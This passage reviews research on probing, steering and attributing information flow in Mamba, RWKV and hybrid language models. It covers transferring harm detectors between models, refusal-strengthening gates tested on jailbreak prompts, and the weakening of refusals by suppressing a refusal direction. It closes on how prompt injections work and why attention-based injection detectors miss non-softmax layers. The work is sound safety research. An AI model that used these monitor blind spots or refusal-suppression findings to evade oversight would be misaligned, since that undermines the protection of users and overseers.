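*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) explains that the condition RᵀR = I lets R rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it, so all distances and angles stay the same. Finding the best R under this condition is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. The singular value decomposition factors X_t X_sᵀ into U Σ Vᵀ, and dropping the stretching factors in Σ gives R = U Vᵀ. A probe with weights w in Llama then becomes a probe with weights R w in Falcon-Mamba.

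Without the condition, the natural choice is ridge regression, which can stretch some directions and flatten others:

W = X_t X_sᵀ (X_s X_sᵀ + λI)⁻¹

A flexible map like this can make two models look more alike than they are. It can amplify a faint feature of the source until it matches a prominent feature of the target, or send many unrelated source directions to the same place. Bosco and Srinivasan saw this with random Llama directions, which should have had almost no relation to the target's refusal direction. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, but after a ridge map, some of the random Llama directions reached 0.515 with the refusal direction. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) raises the same concern about studies that fit neural networks to human behaviour, where a good fit from adjustable weights may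 not reflect a shared representation. By contrast, a rotation can succeed only if the geometry of the two models was already similar.

Bosco and Srinivasan go too far, though, when they argue that a rotation has no freedom to create a direction. They first standardise every dimension because activation scales differ between models, so the full procedure stretches each axis before rotating. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions also has about 8.4 million free parameters, and they fitted it to at most 250 pairs of activations, from both harmful and harmless prompts. If each model separates the two groups strongly, the fit can line up the two separations even if the models share little else.

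Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, avoid the last problem by fitting the rotation on neutral text, using 600 unlabelled sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset. They carried probes between all 30 ordered pairs of six models, including the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, the carried probes had a median AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for probes fitted on the target model. These medians are taken across models, so they don't isolate the hybrid, but they make it much less likely that the choice of prompts explains Bosco and Srinivasan's result.

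The rotation also worked better in practice. Ridge regression and neural networks matched the neutral sentences more closely, but the probes they carried had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 across four tasks, compared with 0.88 for the rotation. Unlike a rotation, which can't shrink any direction, ridge regression reduces its error on neutral text by shrinking directions that hardly vary in that text, including some that the probes use.

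A transported probe can have a high AUROC even when the two models use different directions. On one task built from mathematics problems, Alpman and Altun's transported probes kept about 95% of the native probes' above-chance AUROC, although the transported and native directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.13.

### How well the detector transferred

The Llama detector separated harmful prompts from ordinary instructions on Falcon-Mamba with an AUROC of 1.00. This test is easy because the two sets differ in wording as well as content. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore also built pairs of harmful and benign prompts matched in length and sentence structure. A probe that used only surface features scored 0.54 on these pairs, while the Llama detector still scored 1.00, the same as a detector trained on Falcon-Mamba.

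To avoid perfect scores, they divided XSTest into eight categories of harm, held out one at a time, and fitted the rotation and both probes on the other seven. The transported and native probes each averaged 0.95. On discrimination, the hardest category, the native probe scored 0.78 and the transported probe 0.75.

Across the eight categories, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99. Bosco and Srinivasan take this as proof that the map did not simply find Falcon-Mamba's own harm direction. But a map that had found exactly that direction would also reproduce the native probe's scores in every category, so the correlation can't rule this out. The close match is still encouraging for anyone who wants to use the detector, but it does little to explain why the transfer works.

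Their mispairing control is more informative. They refitted the rotation after pairing each Llama activation with a Falcon-Mamba activation from a different prompt, and the AUROC fell to 0.33. The exact value means little, since a wrong rotation points the probe in an arbitrary direction and can reverse part of the ranking. But the drop shows that the rotation depends on pairing the prompts correctly. A stricter control would mispair prompts only within each group, so harmful prompts would still be paired with harmful prompts. If the detector still worked, the rotation would need only the contrast between the groups, not a match between individual prompts. The paper does not report this test.

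The detector also scored 1.00 on RWKV-6 and Zamba2, compared with 0.43 and 0.52 with mispaired prompts. Zamba2's vectors have only 3,584 dimensions, so the map into them cannot preserve all 4,096 of Llama's. Neither model was tested on held-out categories, and perfect scores can hide differences that a harder test would show.

Suppressing the transported direction also weakened refusals in all three targets. The effect was clearly larger than that of suppressing a random direction in Falcon-Mamba and at Zamba2's Mamba outputs, larger by a smaller margin in RWKV-6, and not decisively different at Zamba2's attention outputs. RWKV-6 and Zamba2-7B are each represented by a single safety-tuned checkpoint, whereas Bosco and Srinivasan could repeat much of their Falcon-Mamba work on a second model, Falcon3-Mamba-7B.

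Harmfulness is a favourable case for transfer because it is a property of the prompt and so is the same for every model. Alpman and Altun also tried to predict sycophancy, which they defined as a model changing its answer to match the user's bias. Different models do this on different prompts. The scores of their mean-difference probes fell from 0.78 on the original model to 0.71 after transfer, and those of their logistic probes fell from 0.82 to 0.62. Good results for a harm detector are therefore weak evidence that a detector for a model's own behaviour would transfer.

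### When the new model has few labels

A transported detector is useful only if it beats one trained directly on the new model. Bosco and Srinivasan compared the two on Falcon-Mamba, using 4 to 64 labelled prompts. The directly trained detector was a mean-difference direction computed from those prompts alone. The transported detector used the same prompts to fit a map from Llama to Falcon-Mamba, then carried over a direction estimated from Llama's much larger labelled set. Both were tested on a category of harm that the Falcon-Mamba labels did not cover.

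The transported direction outperformed the one trained from scratch at every label budget. Its AUROC was 0.78 against 0.75 with 4 labels, and 0.92 against 0.87 with 64. With 64 labels and a threshold that allowed false alarms on 5% of benign prompts, it detected 74.2% of harmful prompts, compared with 62.8%. At 1% false alarms, the figures were 65.7% and 57.9%. It did better in seven of the eight held-out categories, so the gain does not come from one unusual category.

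These numbers come from the ridge map, so they are evidence that borrowing from another model helps, but not that a rotation helps. The advantage also disappeared when the labels covered the kinds of harm in the test, because both methods then reached 1.00 with only four labels.

The comparison leaves out a simpler option, which is to run Llama's labelled prompts through Falcon-Mamba and train a native detector on all of them. This is possible because the labels describe the prompts, not the model. Alpman and Altun recommend it whenever the original texts are available, since it takes little compute and usually works better. Transfer makes sense when the texts are private, deleted or held by another company. Even then, a few new labels may be enough, since a single transported probe in their study was worth at most four labelled prompts on the target model when tested on XSTest.

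### Where to estimate the direction

Bosco and Srinivasan's second main claim is about the write site. In Falcon-Mamba, this is each Mamba block's output before it joins the residual stream. In a Transformer they use the attention output, and in RWKV-6 they use the output of the time-mix block, which plays a similar role to attention.

They tested the claim with a gate that strengthens refusals. If the detector flags a prompt, the gate adds the refusal direction to the output of several layers throughout the response:

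y_t ← y_t + α u_ℓ

The number α sets the strength. They then measured how often jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safety training, still produced a harmful answer. Another language model judged the answers. On the Falcon-Mamba responses checked by two people, it agreed with their shared verdict 94.8% of the time.

| Model | Where the gate acted | Harmful answers without gate | With gate |
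|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | Mamba block output | 98.0% | 5.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Attention output | 98.0% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attention output | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| RWKV-6 | Time-mix output | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Zamba2 | Attention output | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Zamba2 | Mamba output | 31.7% | 5.0% |

Each of these directions came from the model it was tested on, not from another model. The effect on Falcon-Mamba is far larger than the weak refusal steering that Paulo and colleagues found on a smaller Mamba with multiple-choice questions. The RWKV-6 result is based on 40 prompts, and its two confidence intervals overlap.

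Work on Transformers gives one reason steering might still work without attention weights. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found that refusal steering acts mainly on the information that attention heads move, and depends little on the query and key scores that determine which tokens the heads attend to.

Directions estimated in the residual stream did much worse in the same kind of gate, often turning the response into repetitive text. But the stream's activations are also larger than a single layer's output, by a factor of 7.8 in Falcon-Mamba and 27.9 in Mistral. The failure could have come from where the gate added the direction, the strength of the push, or the direction itself. To separate these, Bosco and Srinivasan kept the absolute size of the push the same and varied the rest.

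| Direction estimated at | Direction added at | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write site | Write site | 6% | 15% |
| Write site | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

The percentages are again the share of harmful answers, although the 100% consists largely of broken text that the judge counted as harmful. Changing where the direction was estimated made a clear difference, but changing where the gate added it did not.

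For Falcon-Mamba, the first two rows had to agree. A Mamba block only adds its output to the stream, so adding a vector to the output or to the sum gives the same result. Mistral is the real test of whether location matters, because a vector added at the attention output also passes through the same layer's MLP, while one added at the end of the layer does not. The results of 15% and 23% are compatible with no difference at 100 prompts per condition, but at other strengths the two locations sometimes diverged. The finding that location is irrelevant is therefore well supported only at the chosen strength.

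Why would the direction depend on where it is estimated? Since the stream is a running sum, so is its mean difference:

Δμ_stream = Δμ_embedding + Δμ_layer 1 + … + Δμ_layer ℓ

A direction estimated in the stream therefore reflects all the differences between harmful and harmless prompts that have accumulated up to that layer, including vocabulary and topic. The write site contains only what the latest layer adds. This may explain why the direction estimated there is cleaner, though the experiment does not test this explanation.

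Residual-stream directions can be useful, and Arditi and colleagues built their result on them. In a finer sweep on Llama, Bosco and Srinivasan found that a push of 5% of the stream's typical size cut harmful answers from 27.5% to 7.5% and left the text coherent. At 10%, the text began to break down. The main advantage of the write site is that a wider range of strengths works there.

The site also need not be an attention output. The MLP output worked at least as well on Mistral, where it cut harmful answers from 100% to 0% in a test that scaled the strength at each site to that site's own activations. The best attention result in that test was 85%. This fits with the findings of a study of Transformers before and after safety training. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 such pairs and found that harm was easiest to read from attention outputs, especially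 in early layers, while late MLP outputs did most to push the model towards refusal. Falcon-Mamba has no separate MLPs, so a Transformer rule about which component to use can't be applied to it directly.

The rule also applies more to steering than to detection. Harm was detectable in Llama's residual stream with an AUROC of 1.00, and the detector that Bosco and Srinivasan carried to RWKV-6 was trained on that stream. Someone who only wants to monitor a model has less reason to look for its write site.

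### Reading harm from the step size

Mamba also computes quantities that a Transformer lacks, and these can be probed for harm. Bosco and Srinivasan fitted a separate probe to each quantity that Falcon-Mamba computes from the current token. On the prompts matched for wording, the step size Δ gave an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.79 for B and 0.78 for C. The block output gave 0.99. Across five base Mamba models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters, the AUROC for Δ ranged from 0.89 to 0.99.

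Falcon-Mamba can refuse harmful prompts without an input-dependent Δ, the parameter that controls how much each token writes to the recurrent state. When Δ was fixed at its average over all inputs, so that it could no longer respond to the prompt, the model refused 95.8% of harmful prompts, compared with 91.7% before, and harm remained fully readable at the block output. The information evidently reached the output by other routes. Δ also varies for reasons unrelated to harm, such as the state sink at boundary tokens.

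The refusal rates come from only 24 responses and differ by a single refusal. A drop of ten percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. The result is good evidence that refusal does not depend mainly on changes in Δ, but not that Δ has no effect.

Codestral-Mamba, a Mamba-2 model, showed the same gap between detecting harmful requests and controlling refusals, but for a different reason. Its developer trained it mainly for code, and it rarely refuses harmful requests. A probe on its block outputs could still identify them with an AUROC of 1.00, but adding the refusal direction never produced refusals, and adding it more strongly only damaged the text. An evaluator who saw the probe's perfect score might wrongly conclude that the model had effective safety training.

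Transformers have the same problem. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a direction that identified made-up entities with an AUROC of 1.000 but barely changed whether the model invented facts about them. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied the gap more systematically in Llama, Gemma and the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B. They varied λ in a family of directions,

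w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Σ_W describes how activations vary within each class and Δμ is the difference between the class means. Small values of λ favour directions that separate the classes cleanly, and very large values give the plain mean difference. The best steering direction lay closer to the mean difference than the best probe did in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Bosco and Srinivasan's choice of a logistic probe for detection and a mean difference for steering is in line with this.

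Steering directions also seem to transfer less well than probes. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, transferred probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance AUROC. Transferred steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 model pairs, although most pairs were inconclusive by the study's preset criteria. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), a rotation transferred steering vectors better than the other maps tested, but the transferred vectors scored 5.6 points below native ones on the paper's faithfulness measure.

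### What limits the gate and the detector

In Bosco and Srinivasan's comparison, the gate was no better a defence than a much simpler rule that returns a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fires. Both stopped all the jailbreak prompts. On OR-Bench-hard, a set of benign prompts that models often mistake for harmful ones, the detector raised false alarms on 21%. The gate refused 46.3% of these prompts and the fixed rule 47.5%, while the unprotected model already refused 32.5%. Bosco and Srinivasan present the gate as a way to test which direction controls refusal, and it doesn't need to outperform the fixed rule for that purpose.

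The fixed refusal is the better choice for long answers. All the gate results above come from 64-token responses. At 256 tokens, harmful answers on Falcon-Mamba rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, and only 10.5% of the gated responses were coherent. No tested strength both protected the model and kept the text readable at that length.

The false alarm rate depends heavily on how an operator sets the threshold. When Alpman and Altun chose a threshold that gave 5% false alarms on an unrelated set of benign prompts, the transported probe flagged 31% of XSTest's safe prompts. A native probe flagged 27%, so most of the problem came from the threshold, not the transfer. With a threshold set on safe prompts of the same kind, false alarms stayed near 5%, and the transported probe caught 81.1% of unsafe prompts, while the native probe caught 86.0%.

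Detectors can also learn the wrong feature. On Falcon-Mamba, Mistral, Llama and Zamba2, a detector trained only on plain prompts often flagged benign requests placed inside a jailbreak template, and in most cases it flagged all of them. Adding such examples to the training data fixed this except at Zamba2's Mamba outputs, where the detector still flagged every one. On RWKV-6, the detector failed in the opposite way. It missed every harmful request placed inside one published template, and so did the version carried over from Llama. On Zamba2, the detector at the attention outputs was usable after retraining, even though suppressing the refusal direction had its clearest effect at the Mamba outputs.

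## Attention maps and knockouts rebuilt for Mamba

Bosco and Srinivasan's detector needs only a vector for each token, but many other Transformer methods start from the table of attention weights, which a pure Mamba model doesn't have. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) showed how to compute a similar table, the hidden attention matrix, from the recurrence. A conference version with more tests followed in 2025. Most later attempts to trace information between tokens in Mamba build on this matrix.

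### Unrolling the recurrence

Take one channel whose state starts at zero. Write aₜ for the retention factor exp(Δₜ A) and bₜ for the write factor Δₜ Bₜ. The first three states are:

h₁ = b₁ x₁

h₂ = a₂ b₁ x₁ + b₂ x₂

h₃ = a₃ a₂ b₁ x₁ + a₃ b₂ x₂ + b₃ x₃

The layer reads the state through Cᵢ, so the weight of token j's input in the output at token i is

αᵢⱼ = Cᵢ (aⱼ₊₁ × … × aᵢ) bⱼ, for j ≤ i

When j = i, there are no retention factors to multiply. Tokens after position i have weight zero. These weights form a matrix α, so y = αx, the same form as an attention head applying its weights to its values.

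In the three-token example from earlier, C and b are always 1, and the retention factors are 0.9 for the second token and 0.1 for the third. The matrix is:

| Output at | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Token 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Token 3 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.19 |

Every softmax row sums to 1, but this row sums to 1.19, so 0.09 is not a 9% share of the third output. Dividing the row by 1.19 would make it a 7.6% share, but would also hide that the second output is larger than the third. Entries in a real model can also be negative, because B and C can have either sign. Ali and colleagues took absolute values and rescaled each map to plot the matrices.

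A real layer also scales each token's input by its step size, which would make the third token's weight in the last row roughly 220 times the second's instead of 10 times.

Ali and colleagues compare Cᵢ to a query and Δⱼ Bⱼ to a key. The product of retention factors has no counterpart in a softmax head. It makes the weight of token j depend on every token between j and i, while a softmax score, before normalisation, depends only on tokens i and j.

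Each channel in Mamba-1 and each head in Mamba-2 has its own attention matrix. A layer can have thousands of these matrices, too many to inspect individually, so Ali and colleagues average over channels. Positive and negative entries can cancel in that average.

### What the matrix leaves out

The hidden attention matrix covers only the recurrence. It omits the short convolution before the recurrence, the SiLU activation that follows the convolution, the gate that multiplies the recurrence's output, the shortcut D xₜ, and the projections into and out of the block.

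The convolution is the biggest obstacle to reading the matrix. In Mamba-1 it spans four tokens, so column j describes a mixture of token j and the three tokens before it. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) gives an example from small models trained to look up values by key. The convolution kept each value in place but shifted each key forward by one position, which put the key and the value that followed it in the same write. A large entry at the value's position would not show that the match came from the token before.

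The matrix also treats Δ, B and C as fixed, although the layer computes them from the tokens. In the example, the third token erased 90% of what the state held, but its entry of 1 reflects only what it wrote. Replacing that token could change the entire row. The matrix therefore shows exactly how the recurrence combined its inputs on one text, but it does not reliably predict what would happen if that text were edited. Softmax weights have the same limitation because the model also computes them from the tokens.

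Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, put several of the missing parts back by multiplying matrices:

H = G α S K

K applies the convolution, S applies the scaling from SiLU, α is the original matrix, and G applies the gate. Mamba-2 needs one more factor for its extra normalisation step. Wolf and colleagues found that the fuller matrix gave better explanations than the original on images and text. They also derived similar matrices for RWKV and other recurrent models.

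Even a perfect account of one layer does not explain the prediction, because later layers transform that layer's output. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) split the final state of Mamba video classifiers into exact contributions from each token, and passed credit back through the convolution to the tokens it had mixed. But because of the later layers, they had to approximate the step from the state to the class score. The first block changed the residual stream by 97% of the stream's length, compared with 23.8% for a typical block, so treating a block's effect as a small change works worst for early blocks.

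### Attributing an output to input tokens

An attribution method scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to an output. Researchers usually test these scores by deleting parts of the input. Deleting the highest-scoring parts should damage the prediction quickly, while deleting the lowest-scoring parts should have little effect.

Ali and colleagues built three methods from the hidden matrix. The simplest averages the raw matrices over layers. Attention rollout, a Transformer method, adds the identity matrix to each layer's map to represent the residual stream, then multiplies the maps of successive layers. Mamba-Attribution also uses gradients, so its scores depend on the class the user asks about.

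Ali and colleagues blacked out between 10% and 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs and measured a vision Mamba's average accuracy. With their method, Mamba-Attribution, accuracy was 16.6% when the highest-scoring pixels were blacked out first and 39.6% when the lowest-scoring were, a gap of 23 points. The gap was also 23 points with rollout, and 17 with the raw attention matrices. The Transformer version of the attribution method had a gap of 33 points on a vision Transformer. Ali and colleagues warn against using these gaps to rank architectures, because a Mamba might be more sensitive to black patches. On a text benchmark of school science questions, their method scored 0.918 on a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba when the most relevant words were restored first, compared with 0.920 for a Transformer method on Pythia.

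*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) started from a different Transformer tool, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the model's output score backwards through the network until every input token has a share of it. The total should stay the same at every layer, a rule called conservation. In the simplest form of LRP, each share is the input multiplied by the gradient of the output.

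This simple form breaks conservation in the gate, the SiLU activation and the recurrence of a Mamba block. The gate multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If they are 2x and 3x, the output is 6x², but the gradient times the input is 12x², so the relevance doubles. MambaLRP treats half of the product as a constant, which brings the relevance back to 6x². SiLU multiplies its input x by σ(x), a number between 0 and 1, and MambaLRP holds σ(x) constant. In the recurrence, it holds the input-dependent coefficients constant, which is the same simplification that produces the hidden attention matrix.

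Rezaei Jafari and colleagues scored each method by the difference in results between the two deletion orders, so higher is better. The text columns are for Mamba 2.8B, and the image column is for a small vision Mamba.

| Method | Film reviews | Medical biographies | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.007 | −0.037 | −0.001 |
| Gradient × input | −0.043 | −1.434 | −0.018 |
| Attention rollout | 0.452 | 2.241 | 2.427 |
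| Mamba-Attribution | 0.341 | 5.326 | 2.676 |
| LRP without the Mamba repairs | 0.820 | 5.305 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 7.083 | 4.715 |

Gradient × input, the most direct transfer, did worse than random scores on all three tasks. An LRP version with an existing fix for normalisation layers did fairly well on text even without the Mamba repairs. Of those repairs, the one to the recurrence matters most. On film reviews with a 130-million-parameter Mamba, leaving it out cut the score from 1.978 to 0.577, compared with 1.721 without the gate repair and 1.943 without the SiLU repair.

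Ali and colleagues' 2025 version reports the opposite ranking on a different test, which compares each map with the outline of the object in the photograph. Mamba-Attribution reached 74.7% pixel accuracy, against 71.2% for the LRP method. But a map can score well on this test without showing what the model used. In one photograph, MambaLRP traced the prediction partly to a watermark in Chinese. The outline test would count that as a mistake even if the watermark did influence the model. The deletion test is more relevant for an evaluator looking for hidden shortcuts.

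### Splitting each layer's output with LaTIM

Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LATIM*, wanted to know which token fed which other token inside a layer. Their method, LaTIM, writes the layer's output at token i as a sum of vectors, one from each earlier token j:

yᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢ(xⱼ)

Each vector includes the effects of the convolution, recurrence, D shortcut, gate and output projection. Its length is the entry in the token-by-token table, although the method can also turn the vectors into scores in other ways.

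SiLU prevents an exact split into per-token contributions. If two tokens each contribute 1 through the convolution, SiLU(2) is 1.76, but SiLU(1) + SiLU(1) is only 1.46. LaTIM applies SiLU to each piece separately, which causes an error that grew from 0.21 in the first third of a Mamba-2's layers to 0.57 in the last third. When Pitorro and Treviso trained a version of the model without this SiLU, the split became exact and translation quality hardly changed (83.3 compared with 83.4 on COMET).

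The researchers ran two tests with known answers. In the first, Mamba models with 13 million parameters learned to copy a string of 50 tokens, so each copied token should draw on its original or an immediate neighbour. In the second, Mamba models translated German into English, and they compared the maps with human word alignments. The translation column shows the error for a 370-million-parameter Mamba-1, so lower is better.

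| Method | Copying, Mamba-1 (AUROC) | Copying, Mamba-2 (AUROC) | Translation alignment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden attention | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| MambaLRP | 0.40 | Not defined | 0.47 |
| LaTIM, vector length | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| LaTIM, whole-model version | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.69 |

MambaLRP did worse than guessing on copying but nearly matched the best method on translation. The translation scores for hidden attention and LaTIM's vector length come from the single best layer, which is hard to choose without human alignments, while MambaLRP combines all layers. Among the methods that cover the whole model, MambaLRP scored clearly highest on translation.

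These results suggest using MambaLRP to find which words influenced a model's answer and LaTIM to find which tokens influenced which others within a layer. The raw matrix did worse than both on translation, and its main advantage is simplicity. For images, *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) offers a stronger option than MambaLRP and reports significantly higher deletion scores on two sizes of VMamba, a vision model.

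LaTIM has also helped explain a failure. Pitorro and Treviso hid two numbered keys in a text and asked Mamba-2 for one of them. The 1.4-billion-parameter model succeeded 81.7% of the time when the requested key came first and 43.6% when it came second. In both cases, LaTIM's maps showed the model relying heavily on the first key. The maps suggest where the drop comes from, though an evaluator could have found the drop itself from outputs alone.

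### Finding and editing a stored fact

Attribution maps show where information appears to flow, but researchers have to intervene on the model to test whether it depends on that flow. The standard example is factual recall. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) traced it in Transformers to middle-layer MLPs at the tokens naming the subject. Mamba has no separate MLPs, so it was unclear what the equivalent would be.

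Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, repeated the work on a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1 and a Pythia of the same size. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The model first completes "Michael Jordan professionally played" with "basketball". Then it runs on the same prompt about Pelé, where the answer is "soccer", and the researchers copy in one activation from the first run. The indirect effect is the share of the lost probability that this restores:

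IE = (p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

Here p is the probability of "basketball" in each run. A score of 1 means that copying the single activation fully restored that probability.

Across 400 facts, patching the residual stream had strong effects in two places, as in Transformers: at the last token of the subject in early to middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in late layers. The effect shifted abruptly from the first to the second after layer 46 of 64. Up to that layer, patching the end of the prompt had almost no effect, and after it, the same patch restored the answer completely.

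Inside the Mamba block, the output of the recurrence had strong effects only at the end of the prompt, much as attention does in GPT models. But no component had effects only at the subject, as a Transformer's MLPs do. The gate came closest, but its effects were weak. Blocking the path through the output projection did the most damage at both positions, partly because everything a Mamba block computes has to pass through that projection.

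To edit a fact, Sen Sharma and colleagues used ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats a weight matrix W as a memory that returns a value for each key. ROME records the matrix's input at the last subject token as the key k, searches for an output v that would make the model give the new answer, and adds a simple correction to the weights:

(W + Δ_W) k ≈ v

The correction Δ_W has rank one, so it acts along a single input direction and should leave other facts intact. The researchers tried 2,000 edits per layer on each of three Mamba matrices: the projection into the convolution and recurrence, the projection into the gate, and the output projection. They checked whether the new answer became more probable than the old one, whether this held for rephrased prompts, and whether similar subjects kept their own answers.

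ROME could edit facts through all three matrices over a range of early and middle layers, and the output projection worked best. After about layer 43, edits to the output projection and the gate no longer generalised well, which is close to the handover seen in the tracing. ROME transferred to Mamba, but its success is weak evidence of where a fact is stored, because the same edit can work in three different matrices and many layers. Earlier work on Transformers had already found that the places tracing identifies are not always the best ones to edit.

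### Cutting paths between tokens

Attention knockout tests whether the answer depends on information passing from one token to another. In a Transformer, the researcher blocks a single entry of the attention matrix in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much the probability of the correct answer falls.

Sen Sharma and colleagues first tried the obvious Mamba equivalent of attention knockout, subtracting one token's contribution from the recurrence's output at another. Information from the blocked token often still reached the later one, because the convolution had already copied some of it into the next three positions, and the SiLU nonlinearity made it hard to work out how much to subtract there. They instead replaced the token's input to the convolution and recurrence with an average, which hides the token from all later tokens rather than from just one.

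Hiding the subject in windows of ten layers hurt predictions most in the early layers, which use it to assemble names that span several tokens, and in layers 43 to 48, which pass it on to later positions. Hiding the other words, which specify what the prompt asks about the subject, in early to middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 50%. Because the method blocks information from reaching every later token, it can't show that the information went directly to the end of the prompt.

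In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) went back to cutting single entries of the hidden matrix. They set chosen entries to zero in windows of nine layers, on 672 facts that all the main models recalled correctly. They tested Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba against GPT-2, and checked the Transformer patterns on Llama 3 and Mistral.

| Path cut to the last token | Mamba models | GPT-2 |
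|---|---|---|
| From the subject | Large drop in middle-to-late layers | Large drop in middle-to-late layers |
| From the relation words | Matters in late layers | Matters in very early layers |
| From the last token itself | Large effect in Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, not in Mamba-2 | Little effect |
| From the first token | Little effect | Clear drop |

The result for the subject is the strongest. It held in every model and size, and the sensitive layers were about 70% of the way through the network. Layers 43 to 48 of the 64-layer Mamba are 67% to 75% of the way through, so two quite different ways of blocking information show it moving at a similar depth.

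The leak that Sen Sharma and colleagues found probably doesn't undermine the results of the finer cuts where the probability fell. Information that leaks past a cut normally makes the measured drop too small, so a large drop is still evidence that the path matters. A cut with no effect is harder to interpret, because the information may have travelled through a neighbouring position.

The convolution also complicates the result for the last token. That token's entry in the hidden matrix mixes the last four tokens, which in a short prompt often include the relation words, so some of Mamba-1's apparent reliance on the last token may be reliance on those words. That can't be the whole explanation, since Mamba-2 also has a short convolution but doesn't show the effect.

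In the same experiment, Endy and colleagues cut the last token's path to itself in the final layers of Mamba-1, and the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. They don't explain why. A model that becomes almost certain when it loses information is probably operating outside its normal range, so the size of a change after a knockout shouldn't be taken as a measure of how much information the path carried.

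Endy and colleagues also sorted Mamba's channels by how slowly they lose information. Cutting the subject's path only in the slowest third had nearly the same effect as cutting it everywhere, while cutting it in the fastest third had almost no effect. This is unsurprising, since the fastest channels retain almost nothing about the subject by the end of the prompt. Still, researchers tracing information over a distance can use this result to start with the slowest channels.

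### Are state-space models attention in another form?

Ali and colleagues argue that Mamba models are attention models, and the algebra supports this. Wolf and colleagues define an attention model as one that mixes tokens linearly, with weights that themselves depend on the tokens. Mamba's recurrence fits this definition, unlike older state-space models with fixed coefficients. Dao and Gu go further in their work on Mamba-2, proving that one class of state-space models is identical to a form of linear attention. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) gives settings that make a gated linear recurrent network equal to linear attention. It also reports that trained networks of this kind can learn to behave that way, while the older LSTM and GRU designs did not.

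All of this concerns attention without the softmax. Ali and colleagues also state a theorem that one Mamba channel can express any function that a single Transformer head can, but their proof removes the softmax from the head and the forgetting from Mamba. This reduces both to linear attention, so the theorem doesn't cover the softmax heads that Transformers use.

A softmax head can reweight earlier tokens at every position, while the one-number state in the three-token example could only shrink them all together. A larger state gives Mamba more freedom because C can emphasise different entries at different tokens, but the size of the state still limits how many independent patterns Mamba can produce.

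The experiments fit this weaker kind of equivalence. In both Mamba and Transformers, the subject's information reaches the end of the prompt about 70% of the way through the network. Mamba's recurrence moves it there, as attention does in a Transformer. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that left-to-right prediction itself causes this pattern, because no model can recognise the subject until the subject ends. If so, the match reflects the shared task and is weaker evidence that the two mechanisms are alike. Patterns that depend on the mechanism differ more, including the timing of the relation words and the weight of the first token. Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 also differ from each other, although both have a hidden attention matrix.

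A knockout also works slightly differently in the two architectures. In a Transformer, it usually sets a score to minus infinity before the softmax, so the remaining weights grow until they again sum to 1. In Mamba, the remaining entries don't change, so cutting the second token from the example's last row lowers the sum from 1.19 to 1.09. Researchers can compare which layers are sensitive in each architecture, but a 30% drop in Mamba isn't equivalent to a 30% drop in GPT-2.

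Neither fact-recall study included a hybrid model, where information can pass from the recurrent state in one layer to softmax attention in the next. Pitorro and Treviso expect LaTIM to need changes for such models. A knockout confined to the softmax layers of Qwen3.5-9B would leave the paths through its 24 Gated DeltaNet layers open, so a null result could just mean that the fact passed through those layers instead.

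## Prompt-injection detectors on hybrid and state-space models

Some safety tools, including several prompt-injection detectors, read attention weights while a model is in use. On a hybrid, they cover only the softmax layers, as a knockout does, so they miss what happens in the other layers. In a prompt injection, an attacker places an instruction in text that a language model will process, such as an email or a web page, so that the model carries out the attacker's task instead of the intended one. This can work because the model receives its trusted instructions and the untrusted text as one sequence of tokens, with no firm boundary between them. An injection is direct if the user writes it and indirect if it arrives through outside content. Indirect injections are a particular danger for agents, which read documents and use tools on a user's behalf.

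### How Attention Tracker works

When a model starts its answer, it computes the first word at the last token of the prompt. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, found that certain attention heads at this position normally put much of their weight on the trusted instruction. During an injection, much of that weight moves to the injected instruction, and their detector measures the shift. For each head, it adds up the attention weights αᵢ from the last token to the tokens of the trusted instruction I:

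Attn(I) = Σ αᵢ, over all tokens i in I

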